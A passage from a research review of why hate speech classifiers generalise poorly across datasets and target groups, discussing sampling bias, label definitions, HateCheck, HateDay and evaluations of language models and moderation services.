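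| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 33% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Models trained on near-random data score higher on average, but mostly because they do well on each other's data (70 to 86), where most abuse contains an openly abusive word. On the three topic-based datasets they score 60 to 66, while models trained on one topic-based dataset and tested on another score 53 to 62. Near-random collection therefore gives a modest advantage on the harder tests. Waseem's score falls furthest, by 22 points, and Kumar's falls by only 8, so collecting by topic doesn't always lower scores by the same amount.

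The six datasets also come from different platforms. To remove that difference, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew topic samples and random samples from the same source. They did this with Wikipedia comments and again with news site comments, using samples of 20,000 posts. The topic samples, collected with words such as "immigration" and "feminism", were harder to classify. For Wikipedia comments, F1 on the abusive class was 52.0 on topic samples and 65.6 on random samples. For news comments, it was 28.9 on topic samples and 33.7 on random samples.

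Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method, which they say has an effect of about 1%. That figure fits the accuracy on the news comments (91.7 against 92.8) but not the F1 scores, which differ by 14 and 5 points. The gap between the two sources is indeed larger, at 32 points for random samples. But they tested each model on the same kind of sample it was trained on, so their results show that topic samples are harder to classify, not that models trained on them generalise worse. Also, only 6% to 9% of the posts in their topic samples were abusive, compared with 35% in Waseem's.

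Keyword searches also miss hate that nobody thought to search for. *NaijaHate* (2024) introduced a dataset of Nigerian tweets, trained ten models on tweets chosen partly by keyword, and ran them on 100 million random tweets. Hate was more varied in the random tweets than in the training data. It was also very rare, at about 0.16%, so researchers keep using keywords because annotators would otherwise have to read some 600 random tweets to find one hateful one.

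This cause affects topic-specific datasets most, because their search terms define them. It also affects generic datasets built from word lists. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* noted in 2025 that the word list used to build the Davidson dataset includes harmless words such as "India".

### Harmless posts about one platform

A classifier learns from normal posts as well as hateful ones, and the normal posts can also share a topic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied this in Wikipedia Detox, a collection of 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. About a tenth of the comments are toxic, which here means rude or hateful enough to make someone leave the discussion.

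They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic. It doesn't use the toxicity labels. They tried between 10 and 30 topics, kept 20 because the words within each topic were then most alike in meaning, and assigned every comment to its most probable topic. Then they read the top words of each topic and sorted the topics into three categories:

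- Two topics are general, with words such as "think" and "time". They cover 26% of the comments and 47% of the toxic ones.
- Seven contain swearing, personal attacks or references to groups such as Muslims or gay people. They cover 20% of the comments and 35% of the toxic ones.
- Eleven are about Wikipedia itself, with words such as "edit", "page" and "copyright". They cover 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

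Next, they trained BERT on the comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem datasets. The table gives the share of each class that the model labelled correctly, first with all the training comments and then with the Wikipedia topics removed.

| Test tweets | All comments | Without the harmless Wikipedia-topic comments | Without any Wikipedia-topic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
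| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing more than half of the dataset left macro-F1 on Wikipedia at 0.89 and improved almost all the results on Twitter. The gains are small, and a change in class balance may explain part of them. Without the harmless Wikipedia-topic comments, there are about four normal comments for every toxic one instead of more than nine. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that a larger share of toxic comments makes a model flag more posts of every kind. But this doesn't explain why the model also correctly labelled slightly more of the normal tweets.

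When BERT was trained on Wikipedia topics alone, it flagged far too many ordinary tweets. It had apparently learned that normal text is about editing Wikipedia, so it was more likely to flag text about anything else. With the classes balanced, training on 30,000 comments gave the same results as training on 10,000.

Even the best version missed 70% of the sexist tweets, so the topics of the normal class explain only a small part of the failure on topic-specific hate. The macro-F1 on Twitter is still about 0.9 because 72% of the offensive test tweets are Founta's "abusive" ones, which mostly contain open insults. The model caught nearly every offensive test tweet in the swearing topic, but it also flagged about three quarters of the few normal ones.

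The problem is most obvious in generic datasets, which take large numbers of harmless posts from one platform or a short period. The harmless posts in Founta's dataset, for example, come from less than two weeks in 2017. The newer experiments on languages and synthetic texts change the hateful and harmless posts at the same time, so they neither confirm nor contradict this result.

### Words tied to one target

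*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* found that classifiers trained on hate against one group often fail on another. It also used SAGE, a statistical model that finds words much more frequent in one part of a collection than in the whole, to list the ten most typical words for each group.

Most of these words are names for the group, many of them derogatory. The others come from stereotypes, current politics or the group's history. For Jews, they include "gas" and "oven", which refer to the Holocaust. For Muslims and Arabs they include "terrorist" and "bomb", for LGBTQ+ people "bathroom", and for Black people "BLM" (Black Lives Matter). Learning to rely on "bomb" does almost nothing to help a model recognise hatred of women.

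Even a dataset about a single group can mix several kinds of hate, because the groups are not uniform. Some of the words typical of hatred of white people insult the poor, and one is a slur for white women who have relationships with Black men. "Catholic" is typical of hatred of Christians, and the Ku Klux Klan, for instance, has attacked Catholics as outsiders.

Another of the team's results suggests that a classifier does use the listed words, which the word list alone doesn't prove. The team trained a simple classifier that only weighs individual words. It scored at least 10 points lower than DistilBERT but showed a similar pattern of good and bad transfer between groups. If most of the loss came from subtler features of language, the two classifiers would probably have transferred badly between different groups.

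Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) found further evidence in a much larger experiment. They trained 1,698 classifiers on nine English datasets, tested them within and across datasets, and trained another model to predict how well each classifier would generalise. One of the most useful predictors was the share of words in the test data that do not appear in the training data.

Limited vocabulary affects both kinds of dataset. A topic-specific dataset has a narrow vocabulary by design. The vocabulary of a generic one depends on which groups are common in it, and many datasets don't record that. Bokaei and colleagues' 2026 study of 14 languages fits this explanation, since open, extreme hate transferred well and allusions to one country's history did not.

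### Hate that counts as harmless

The normal class of a topic-specific dataset can contain hate speech about other topics. Under the guidelines for the women's half of HatEval, a tweet counts as misogynous only if it is related to women. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models* (2020) notes that HatEval's annotators labelled hate against other groups, such as men, as not hateful.

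*Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability* (Atapattu, Herath and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the writer calls someone "gay" and adds an insult usually aimed at women. Annotators labelled it not misogynous because the phrase commonly refers to a man. Davidson's annotators tended to see homophobic slurs as hateful, so they might well have labelled it hate speech.

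Suppose a misogyny dataset contains 100 racist tweets that don't mention women, all labelled normal, and a racism dataset contains 300 similar tweets, all labelled hateful. For any kind of tweet, a classifier learns to output a probability close to the share of similar training tweets labelled hateful.

- Trained on the misogyny dataset alone, it has seen 0 hateful labels in 100, so it learns that racist language is a sign of a harmless tweet.
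- Trained on the mixture, it has seen 300 in 400. Its output is about 75%, and it flags such tweets with less confidence than it should.
- If the racism dataset had only 60 such tweets, the share would be 60 in 160, or about 38%. The model would then let them through, even though it had seen 60 correctly labelled examples.

The model can often avoid the contradiction by inferring which dataset a tweet came from, since the two datasets have different search terms, years and authors. It can learn that racist language is hateful in tweets that resemble the racism dataset and harmless in tweets that resemble the misogyny dataset. This works well on held-out tweets from the same two datasets, but the model's behaviour is hard to predict on a moderator's queue, which resembles neither.

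Guessing which dataset a tweet came from can help a model predict its label even when the datasets' labels don't conflict. In the two-class versions that Bourgeade and colleagues used, 7% of Founta's tweets are hateful and 45% of AMI-Evalita's. A model trained on both could start from a 7% probability of hate for a tweet that looks like Founta's and 45% for one that looks like AMI-Evalita's, before considering what either tweet means. An insult that AMI's organisers used as a search term would then raise the score of a harmless joke that contains it.

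Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko left Waseem's normal class out of their tests because it mixes harmless tweets with abuse that is neither racist nor sexist. The published comparisons of generic and specific datasets include no count of such abusive tweets, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect arises in topic-specific datasets and carries over to any mixture that contains them. A generic dataset avoids it if its annotators look for every kind of hate. Zhang and colleagues' synthetic dataset from 2026 should also be less affected, because the language models that wrote it produced both positive and negative views of each of its 34 groups.

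### One label, several definitions

Two datasets can use the label "hate speech" for different things. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the definitions in six datasets and found that some list every case an annotator should mark, while others, including Davidson's, are vague. To test whether classes with similar names contain similar text, they turned each post into a list of numbers that represents the meanings of its words, averaged these over each class, and measured the distances between the averages.

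Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's, but further from Waseem's hate speech and from AMI-Evalita's misogyny. The misogyny was closer to Davidson's "offensive" class than to its hate speech, which may help explain why models trained on Davidson without the offensive class do badly on sexism.

Their measure can't separate definitions from topics, however, because two classes with the same definition will still be far apart if one is about immigrants and the other about women. Fortuna and colleagues also took the uniformity of specific classes, such as Waseem's racist tweets, as a sign that they are well defined, but uniformity can also come from how the texts were collected. Those tweets were the most uniform of all the classes, and a single account wrote nearly all of them, which is enough to explain why they resemble one another.

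In a second test, the team ran Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google and Jigsaw, on all six datasets. Its F1 score for hate speech was higher on Davidson than on HatEval, and lower still on a set of Wikipedia comments. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that each dataset has its own kind of hate speech. Some of the difference may come from how common hate speech is in each dataset, since F1 tends to be lower for rare classes and hate speech is rare in the Wikipedia comments.

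Their 2021 experiment gives better evidence because it measures transfer directly. Models trained on classes such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" generalised better than models trained on "hate speech". Yin and Zubiaga suggest that researchers find it harder to agree on what hate speech is than on what is offensive. Broad classes also contain more swearing, which is much the same in every dataset, so disagreement over definitions may not be the only reason.

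The same experiment found that a model has to do well on its own dataset to generalise. HatEval's immigrant half is an exception, because RoBERTa trained on it did badly on its official test but much better on Waseem's racist tweets.

Differences in how hate speech is defined affect both generic and specific datasets. Generic datasets are more exposed in one respect, because their annotators have to decide what counts as an attack on any group. The 2025 and 2026 studies described so far don't isolate the effect of definitions. A clean test would have the same annotators label the same posts under two definitions.

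### Training and test posts that don't match

HatEval is the clearest case of a dataset whose training and test posts differ. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* describes a competition entry whose F1 fell from about 81% on the training data to 36% on the official test. Atapattu and colleagues, whose own system scored 0.49, examined individual words to find the reason. Every training tweet with the hashtag #buildthatwall was labelled hateful, compared with only about 20% of the test tweets that used it.

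A model that learns from the training tweets to label any tweet with this hashtag as hate will be wrong about four times out of five when the hashtag appears in the test set. This fits the many false positives that the organisers found among the best systems' errors.

Atapattu and colleagues then pooled all the tweets, shuffled them and split them again in the same proportions. About 60% of the tweets with the hashtag were now hateful in every part, and their system's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.73. Montariol and colleagues' random split had a similar effect on the immigrant tweets alone. Hashtags aren't the only cause, since Nozza recovered only 7 points by deleting them.

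Most tweets in the immigrant half date from the same three months, so the different collection dates that Chiril and colleagues blame can't easily explain a shift there. The overall figures that Basile and colleagues report for this half don't reveal a problem either. Hateful tweets make up 40% of the training set and 42% of the test set, and nearly all of them attack immigrants as a group in both. In the women's half, however, the share of hateful tweets aimed at one person rises from 65% in training to 81% in the test.

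The way the organisers selected the tweets may be a better explanation for the immigrant half. Only about 10% of the tweets they annotated contained hate, and they raised this share to about 42% for the competition. If they kept every hateful tweet, they must have dropped about 85% of the harmless ones. If they dropped different kinds of harmless tweet from the training and test sets, the same hashtag could appear only in hateful tweets in one set but also in many harmless ones in the other. Basile and colleagues don't describe this step in enough detail to show whether this happened.

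Time may matter more in other cases, since Bokaei and colleagues' models generalised somewhat better between datasets from overlapping years. Any dataset can go out of date, but a topic-specific one is more at risk if its search terms are the hashtags of a single political campaign.

A dataset can change after publication. Waseem and Hovy released their tweets as ID numbers, so other researchers have to download the text from Twitter. *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022) reports that many of the racist tweets were missing by then, probably because they had been deleted, and that most of the remaining hateful tweets attacked women. Nearly all the racist tweets came from one account, so the loss of that account alone could have removed the topic from the data. Two teams that train on "Waseem" may therefore be training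 on different kinds of hate.

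## Tests of how well models cover each target group

A model can score well on a whole dataset and still miss nearly all the hate speech against one group. Several teams have therefore counted errors separately for each target group, testing models on implicit hate speech, sentences written for the purpose, and a random sample of one day's tweets.

### Implicit hate, sorted by target

After their cross-dataset experiments, Bourgeade and colleagues tested their T5 models on implicit hate, which contains no slurs or open insults. They used the 6,196 implicitly hateful tweets in ElSherief and colleagues' collection of 21,480 English tweets. Annotators had recorded whom each of these tweets attacks and what it implies, and Bourgeade's team sorted the targets by hand into eight groups.

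The table shows the percentage of tweets each model flagged. The bottom row is calculated from the other rows and counts a tweet once for every group it attacks.

| Target | Tweets | Davidson | Founta | Davidson + Founta | Gender mixture | HatEval, immigrants | Waseem, racism | Race mixture | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 801 | 35.6 | 81.9 | 56.7 | 1.1 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 63.2 | 52.1 |
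| Black people | 1,391 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 54.7 | 2.8 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 34.9 | 50.8 |
| Immigrants and refugees | 1,386 | 24.8 | 47.4 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 66.5 | 1.3 | 53.0 | 50.4 |
| Beliefs and religion | 652 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 53.5 | 1.7 | 51.7 | 6.7 | 35.7 | 54.0 |
| Gender | 58 | 31.0 | 41.4 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 5.2 | 17.2 | 48.3 |
| LGBTQIA | 87 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 33.3 | 3.5 | 37.9 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 32.2 |
| Unspecified minorities | 1,147 | 79.4 | 66.6 | 40.5 | 1.2 | 44.9 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
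| Nationality | 203 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 44.8 | 2.0 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 35.0 | 40.4 |
| All groups | 5,725 | 56 | 68 | 44 | 2 | 56 | 8 | 41 | 48 |

The model trained on Founta alone gives the best result for five of the eight groups. The model trained on the gender mixture missed 792 of the 801 attacks on Muslims, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on hatred of women flag almost no hatred of other groups.

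The two race datasets produce very different models. The model trained on Waseem's racism half finds 40% of the attacks on Muslims and almost none of those on other groups. This is consistent with the dataset's makeup, since one account that wrote mostly about Islam produced nearly all the racist tweets. The model trained on HatEval's immigrant tweets flags attacks on many groups, including some that the tweets were not collected to cover.

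Adding data often lowered recall. T5 catches 56% of the tweets when trained on Davidson alone and 68% when trained on Founta alone, but only 44% when trained on both. This drop does not show in its scores on the two datasets' own test sets, where the combined model did slightly better than the single-dataset models (93.9 against 92.7 on Davidson, and 81.4 against 81.1 on Founta). One possible reason for the drop is that every hateful tweet in Davidson contains a term from a word list, so adding Davidson may make the model rely more on open insults, which implicit hate lacks. Nobody has tested this, and each figure comes from a single model.

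The race data show the same pattern. Recall falls from 56% with HatEval's immigrant tweets alone to 41% when Waseem's racism half is added, and to 29% when the gender datasets are added too. Those datasets contain thousands of tweets labelled normal, some of which may attack groups that their annotators were not asked about. Removing Waseem's sexism half from the gender mixture raised recall for every group, including gender, where the number of tweets caught rose from 19 to 27 out of 58.

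Bourgeade and colleagues suggest that combining race and gender data helps a model recognise hate that targets both, since 22 of the 58 gender tweets also attack another group. The combined model caught 27 gender tweets, against 19 for the gender mixture and 10 for the race mixture. The two separate models could have caught up to 29 between them, so the gain can be explained without this effect. Bourgeade and colleagues also warn that the gender and LGBTQIA groups are too small for strong conclusions.

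The test's biggest weakness is that all its tweets are hateful, so it measures only recall, and a model that flagged everything would score 100%. HatEval's result may therefore be inflated, because models trained on it flagged far too many harmless tweets in the original competition. Founta's result may be inflated too. Its normal class is mostly everyday chatter, so a model could learn to flag any serious discussion of Muslims or Black people.

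Some of the tweets would be hard for anyone to judge. One reads like a patronising remark to a friend, and only the annotators' note explains that it implies women are stupid. Bourgeade and colleagues point out that no model could reliably infer this without the rest of the conversation.

### The same sentence about seven groups

A test that includes harmless sentences can distinguish a model that recognises hate from one that reacts to the name of a group. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 29 kinds of test in *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen contain hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as people quoting an insult to condemn it.

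Most of the sentences in HateCheck come from templates such as "I hate [group]", where the group is women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with a sentence's intended label, the team dropped the template it came from. The final set has 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

The team trained one BERT model on Davidson and another on Founta. Unlike Bourgeade's team, they kept the offensive and abusive tweets and counted them as not hateful. They also gave errors on hateful tweets extra weight in training, because these are rare in both datasets. The table gives accuracy on the 421 templates that are identical for all seven groups, and results for the toxicity detector Perspective.

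| Group | BERT trained on Davidson | BERT trained on Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The Davidson and Founta datasets are both topic-generic, but models trained on them do badly on different groups. The Davidson model does badly on women. The Founta model does badly on disabled people, and its results for women and immigrants are also well below those for the remaining groups. The test sentences differ only in the name of the group, so the rest of the wording can't explain these differences.

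Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. The Davidson model caught between 51 and 147 of the hateful sentences about women, depending on how many of the harmless ones it got right, so it missed between 55% and 84% of the hateful sentences. Accuracy also makes the better results look stronger than they are, because a model that flagged every sentence would score 77%, more than either BERT model achieved for any group.

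Davidson's annotation probably explains the result for women. His annotators tended to label sexist words as offensive, and this experiment counted "offensive" as "not hateful". The model classified all 15 harmless uses of a common insult for women as not hateful, but classified all 47 harmless uses of three homophobic slurs by people who have reclaimed them as hateful. It seems to have learned which words Davidson's annotators considered hateful, rather than how people use them.

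HateCheck also gives some support to the suspicion about Founta. The BERT model trained on Founta wrongly flagged 41% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of [group]", and the one trained on Davidson flagged 79%. So a mention of a group is often enough to trigger these models, which would raise their recall on any test made up entirely of hateful tweets. But the implicit-hate test used T5 models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

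Röttger and colleagues warn that good results on HateCheck show only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The templates are short and simple, and leave out hate specific to one group, such as misogynistic stereotypes. They are therefore useful for finding a bias against one group, but they poorly predict how much real hate a model will catch.

### Current language models and moderation services

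Language models that classify posts from written instructions don't depend on a single hate speech dataset, so they might treat groups more evenly. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of these models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the mean of recall on hateful sentences and recall on harmless ones) of at least 0.95.

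Hy4 and DeepSeek still missed more hate against women than against other groups. For each template, Wang and Song subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for women, so that only the group could account for the difference. The excess was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates about women (9%), compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups. GLM's excess was 1.6 points, and MiniMax missed only two templates about women.

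Wang and Song also compared the models' explanations. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of Hy4's 30 misses. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Wang and Song treat the explanations only as stated criteria.

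They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the instructions. The excess error for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. The definition doesn't close the gap, as Wang and Song say, but neither change was statistically significant and the data can't rule out a modest benefit. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration, and it raised Hy4's excess error for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, with the explanation that immigrants were not on the list.

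Wang and Song go too far in calling the gap "structural". It is much smaller than it was for BERT, one of the four models has practically none, and all four come from Chinese companies. Still, a researcher who used Hy4 to compare how often people attack different groups would undercount hatred of women.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Per-group scores can therefore differ because the test sentences differ, even when the model treats the groups alike.

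The same problem affects a much larger test. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on 125 groups, including slurs for some of them. Each test sentence combined "all" or "some", a group, an insulting statement and sometimes a call to harm, giving 7,668 hateful sentences per group. The systems included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. Each system scored how hateful a sentence was from 0 to 1.

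Averaged over all the systems, sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.82, race 0.79, gender 0.77, ideology 0.56, and interest groups, such as animal rights activists, 0.50. The systems also disagreed widely. For identical sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's, and for Christians it ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

Fasching and Lelkes interpret these differences as unequal protection. Some of them may be, but the slurs raise the average scores for race and sexual orientation, and many definitions of hate speech don't cover interest groups. Under such a definition, a low score for an attack on animal rights activists could be correct. The systems also use different scales. OpenAI's service seems to flag a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so the two can score a sentence differently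 and still make the same decision.

Other tests rank the groups differently. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), eight open language models did best on hate against LGBTQ+ people (0.69 on average) and Christians (0.67), and worst on hate against women (0.57) and Black people (0.58). Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, had an 11-point gap in F1 between its best and worst categories and did much worse on race than on religion. Models score lower on hate against women in several tests, but the ranking of groups is not the same in all of them.

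A detector can also fail a group by flagging harmless posts about it. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that on texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful samples and 508 harmless ones, including one that called gay people awesome. Only 15% of its flags were correct. Perspective's accuracy on HateCheck was around 80% for every group, so those results would not have revealed this problem.

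In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services using about five million queries. They found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. All five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, but flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. A service that flags more content about a group therefore does not necessarily protect that group better.

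### A random day on Twitter

Sets of constructed sentences contain a much higher proportion of hate than a moderator's queue. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead tested detectors on a random sample of tweets. They started from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and drew 20,000 original tweets for each of eight languages, including Arabic, English, German and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 for each of four countries where people tweet mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

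Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and wrote down the target of each hateful one. The majority decided the label. All three agreed on 93% of the tweets, though agreement is easier when almost all the tweets are harmless. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The team scored detectors by average precision. This means ranking the posts by the model's hate score, calculating the precision at each hateful post in the ranking, and averaging the results. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the proportion of posts that are hateful. The detectors averaged 9.4% on HateDay, against 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck.

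Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real-world performance. That is right for anyone who has to act on a detector's flags. But the fall in average precision doesn't mean that the models recognise hate nine times worse on ordinary tweets, because average precision drops when hate is rarer. Random ranking would score about 69% on the English version of HateCheck.

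The share of hateful posts in a test set strongly affects how many of a model's flags are right. Suppose a model catches 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a quarter of the posts are hateful, 95% of its flags are right. If 0.7% are hateful, only 30% of its flags are right, even though the model behaves the same way. Comparing results on test sets with the same share of hateful posts would show how much of the fall in performance comes from unfamiliar kinds of hate.

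Part of the fall comes from the content of ordinary tweets. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country ranked as most hateful were offensive but attacked no group. Such tweets are between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. Bourgeade's two-class version of Davidson leaves out the offensive tweets, so a model trained on it isn't trained to tell them apart from hateful ones.

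Perspective did best in most cases, but its score ranged from 6.5% on tweets in Turkish, which it doesn't officially support, to 42.9% on Indian tweets. In Nigeria, a model trained on the NaijaHate dataset scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. This suggests that local data help, although the Nigerian model had an advantage because HateDay's guidelines were partly based on NaijaHate's.

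Tonneau's team also found that trained classifiers beat two language models given only instructions, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. This is weak evidence about current systems, because both models have only 8 billion parameters and the scoring method put them at a disadvantage. The team asked each model about each tweet three times and counted the "hateful" answers, which allows only four possible scores for ranking 20,000 tweets.

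Even with the best detectors, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of hate speech. If they read only 1% of tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of hate speech in most languages and countries.

### The groups that datasets cover and the groups people attack

Hate speech datasets cover some target groups much more often than others. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 papers published up to March 2022, which introduced 492 datasets of hateful communication. Race was a stated target in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Few covered age, body image or social class. Another 36% named no target group, which makes them roughly topic-generic.

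The hateful posts in a dataset don't always match its stated targets. Yu and colleagues searched the hateful posts in 15 widely used English datasets for words associated with 11 categories of target. Among datasets with stated targets, a single unstated category accounted for up to 16% of the hateful posts. Only three of the 15 datasets had makers who both defined the targets and took steps to make sure that exactly those targets appeared in the data.

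The word search also shows that generic datasets can cover target groups unevenly. In Davidson, 33% of the hateful tweets contain a word associated with race, 23% with gender and 23% with sexuality, but only 2% with religion. In Founta, the search found no target in 76% of the posts. This may be partly because the team apparently counted abusive tweets as hateful, since it reports a hateful share of 21% rather than 5%, and general abuse often has no target group.

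These counts don't predict the results on HateCheck. Davidson has far more tweets with words about gender than about religion, but a BERT model trained on it scored 34.9% on women and 72.2% on Muslims. The results depend on how annotators labelled the tweets about a group as well as on how many there are.

The search is also crude. Yu and colleagues checked 33 posts and found that it had identified the right target in 21, or 64% (they report 68%). They couldn't measure how many targets it missed. In the Waseem dataset, the search found almost no attacks on religious groups, although many of the tweets labelled racist concern Islam. It may have missed these attacks, or the team's copy may have lacked tweets that Twitter had since removed.

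Tonneau and colleagues used Yu's counts to compare the targets of hate in datasets with those in tweets. In two thirds of their 12 samples, political hate made up a much larger share of the hateful tweets than of the datasets. It reached 66% of the hate in German, where one example called the Greens vermin. Gender-based hate also often made up a larger share of the tweets than of the datasets. Religious hate made up a smaller share, except in India, where it accounted for 41% of the hate and mostly targeted Muslims.

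Politics was also overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best detectors missed in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender in seven. Lack of training data may be one reason, but the definition of hate is another. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate, whereas HateCheck treats abuse of groups such as capitalists as not hateful. A model that correctly applied HateCheck's definition would therefore lose points on HateDay.

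To test whether the mismatch matters, Tonneau and colleagues measured how closely the targets of the available datasets matched the targets in each sample. The best detector performed better where the match was closer (correlation 0.76). The number of labelled posts available did not correlate significantly with its performance (−0.47). They conclude that covering the right targets may matter more than collecting more data.

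But the correlation is based on only 12 samples, and the English and American ones share the same academic datasets. Each sample also has few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, so the scores are uncertain. India has both a close match and the highest share of hate, and a higher share of hate raises average precision regardless of the match. The share of hate doesn't explain Nigeria's fairly high score, though, since only 0.3% of its tweets are hateful. Recalculating the scores with the same share of hateful tweets in every sample would show how much of the correlation remains.

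## Methods that try to close the gap

Moderators who have no labelled posts about a new kind of hate can also change how they train the model. Researchers have tried several methods with different requirements.

| Method | What it needs besides labelled posts on other topics |
|---|---|
| Learning hatefulness and topic together | A topic label for every post |
| One shared model with an output per dataset | Several labelled datasets |
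| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled posts about the new group |
| Penalising topic words | Unlabelled posts, plus some labelled ones for tuning |
| Balanced synthetic posts | Posts in which annotators have marked the target, the threat and so on |
| Checklist answered by a language model | Ten written questions |
| Instructions to a language model | A written definition (and no labelled posts at all) |

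### Learning several tasks or datasets at once

In multi-task learning, one network trains on several tasks, so that what it learns for one can help with another. Chiril and colleagues trained their models to decide whether a tweet is hateful and to name its topic. In the BERT version, the two tasks share all of BERT, and each has its own small output layer. Training adjusts the shared network to reduce the sum of the two outputs' errors. Together the outputs give one of eight labels, such as "sexism" or "not sexism", so the scores below aren't comparable with those from the team's other experiments.

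| Test set | BERT, one task | BERT, two tasks | Best model with one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism (Waseem) | 0.701 | 0.742 | 0.835 (LSTM) |
| Sexism (Waseem) | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.826 (LSTM) |
| Xenophobia (HatEval) | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.588 (BERT) |
| Misogyny (AMI-Evalita) | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.697 (BERT) |
| Misogyny (AMI-IberEval) | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.818 (BERT) |
| Misogyny (HatEval) | 0.627 | 0.646 | 0.627 (BERT) |

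The second task improved BERT by 1 to 4 points on five of the six test sets. A single-task LSTM still beat the two-task BERT by 9 points on racism and 5 on sexism, although Chiril and colleagues write that the multi-task models outperformed all the others. Adding the second task made that LSTM slightly worse on both topics.

The model may also learn less about hate from the topic labels than it seems to. All the racist and sexist tweets come from Waseem, for instance, so a model can narrow down the topic just by recognising the dataset. The team tested its two-task models only on topics in the training data and used single-output models for unseen topics, so its results don't show whether the second task helps with a new kind of hate.

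The team tried to improve results on unseen topics by adding features from word lists that link words to emotions such as anger and disgust. They reasoned that people express similar emotions in hate speech whoever they attack. The features changed the macro-F1 of the CNN, the best model in those tests, by less than 1 point on every topic. The CNN's averaged recall on unseen racism rose by less than 1 point and stayed close to chance.

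In *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) treated each dataset as a separate task. They trained one BERT on all the datasets, with a separate output for each dataset's labels, so they didn't have to merge labels such as "racism", "offensive" and "profane" into a single scheme at this stage. To classify posts from a new dataset, they then froze BERT, reduced all the training labels to "harmful" and "harmless", and trained one new output on the combined data.

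They used nine datasets, including PubFigs-L, their own collection of 20,327 tweets by American public figures. They tested on each dataset after training on the other eight. For comparison, they trained BERT on each dataset alone and tested it on all the others. The table shows macro-F1.

| Dataset left out | Shared model trained on the other eight | Best BERT trained on one other dataset |
|---|---|---|
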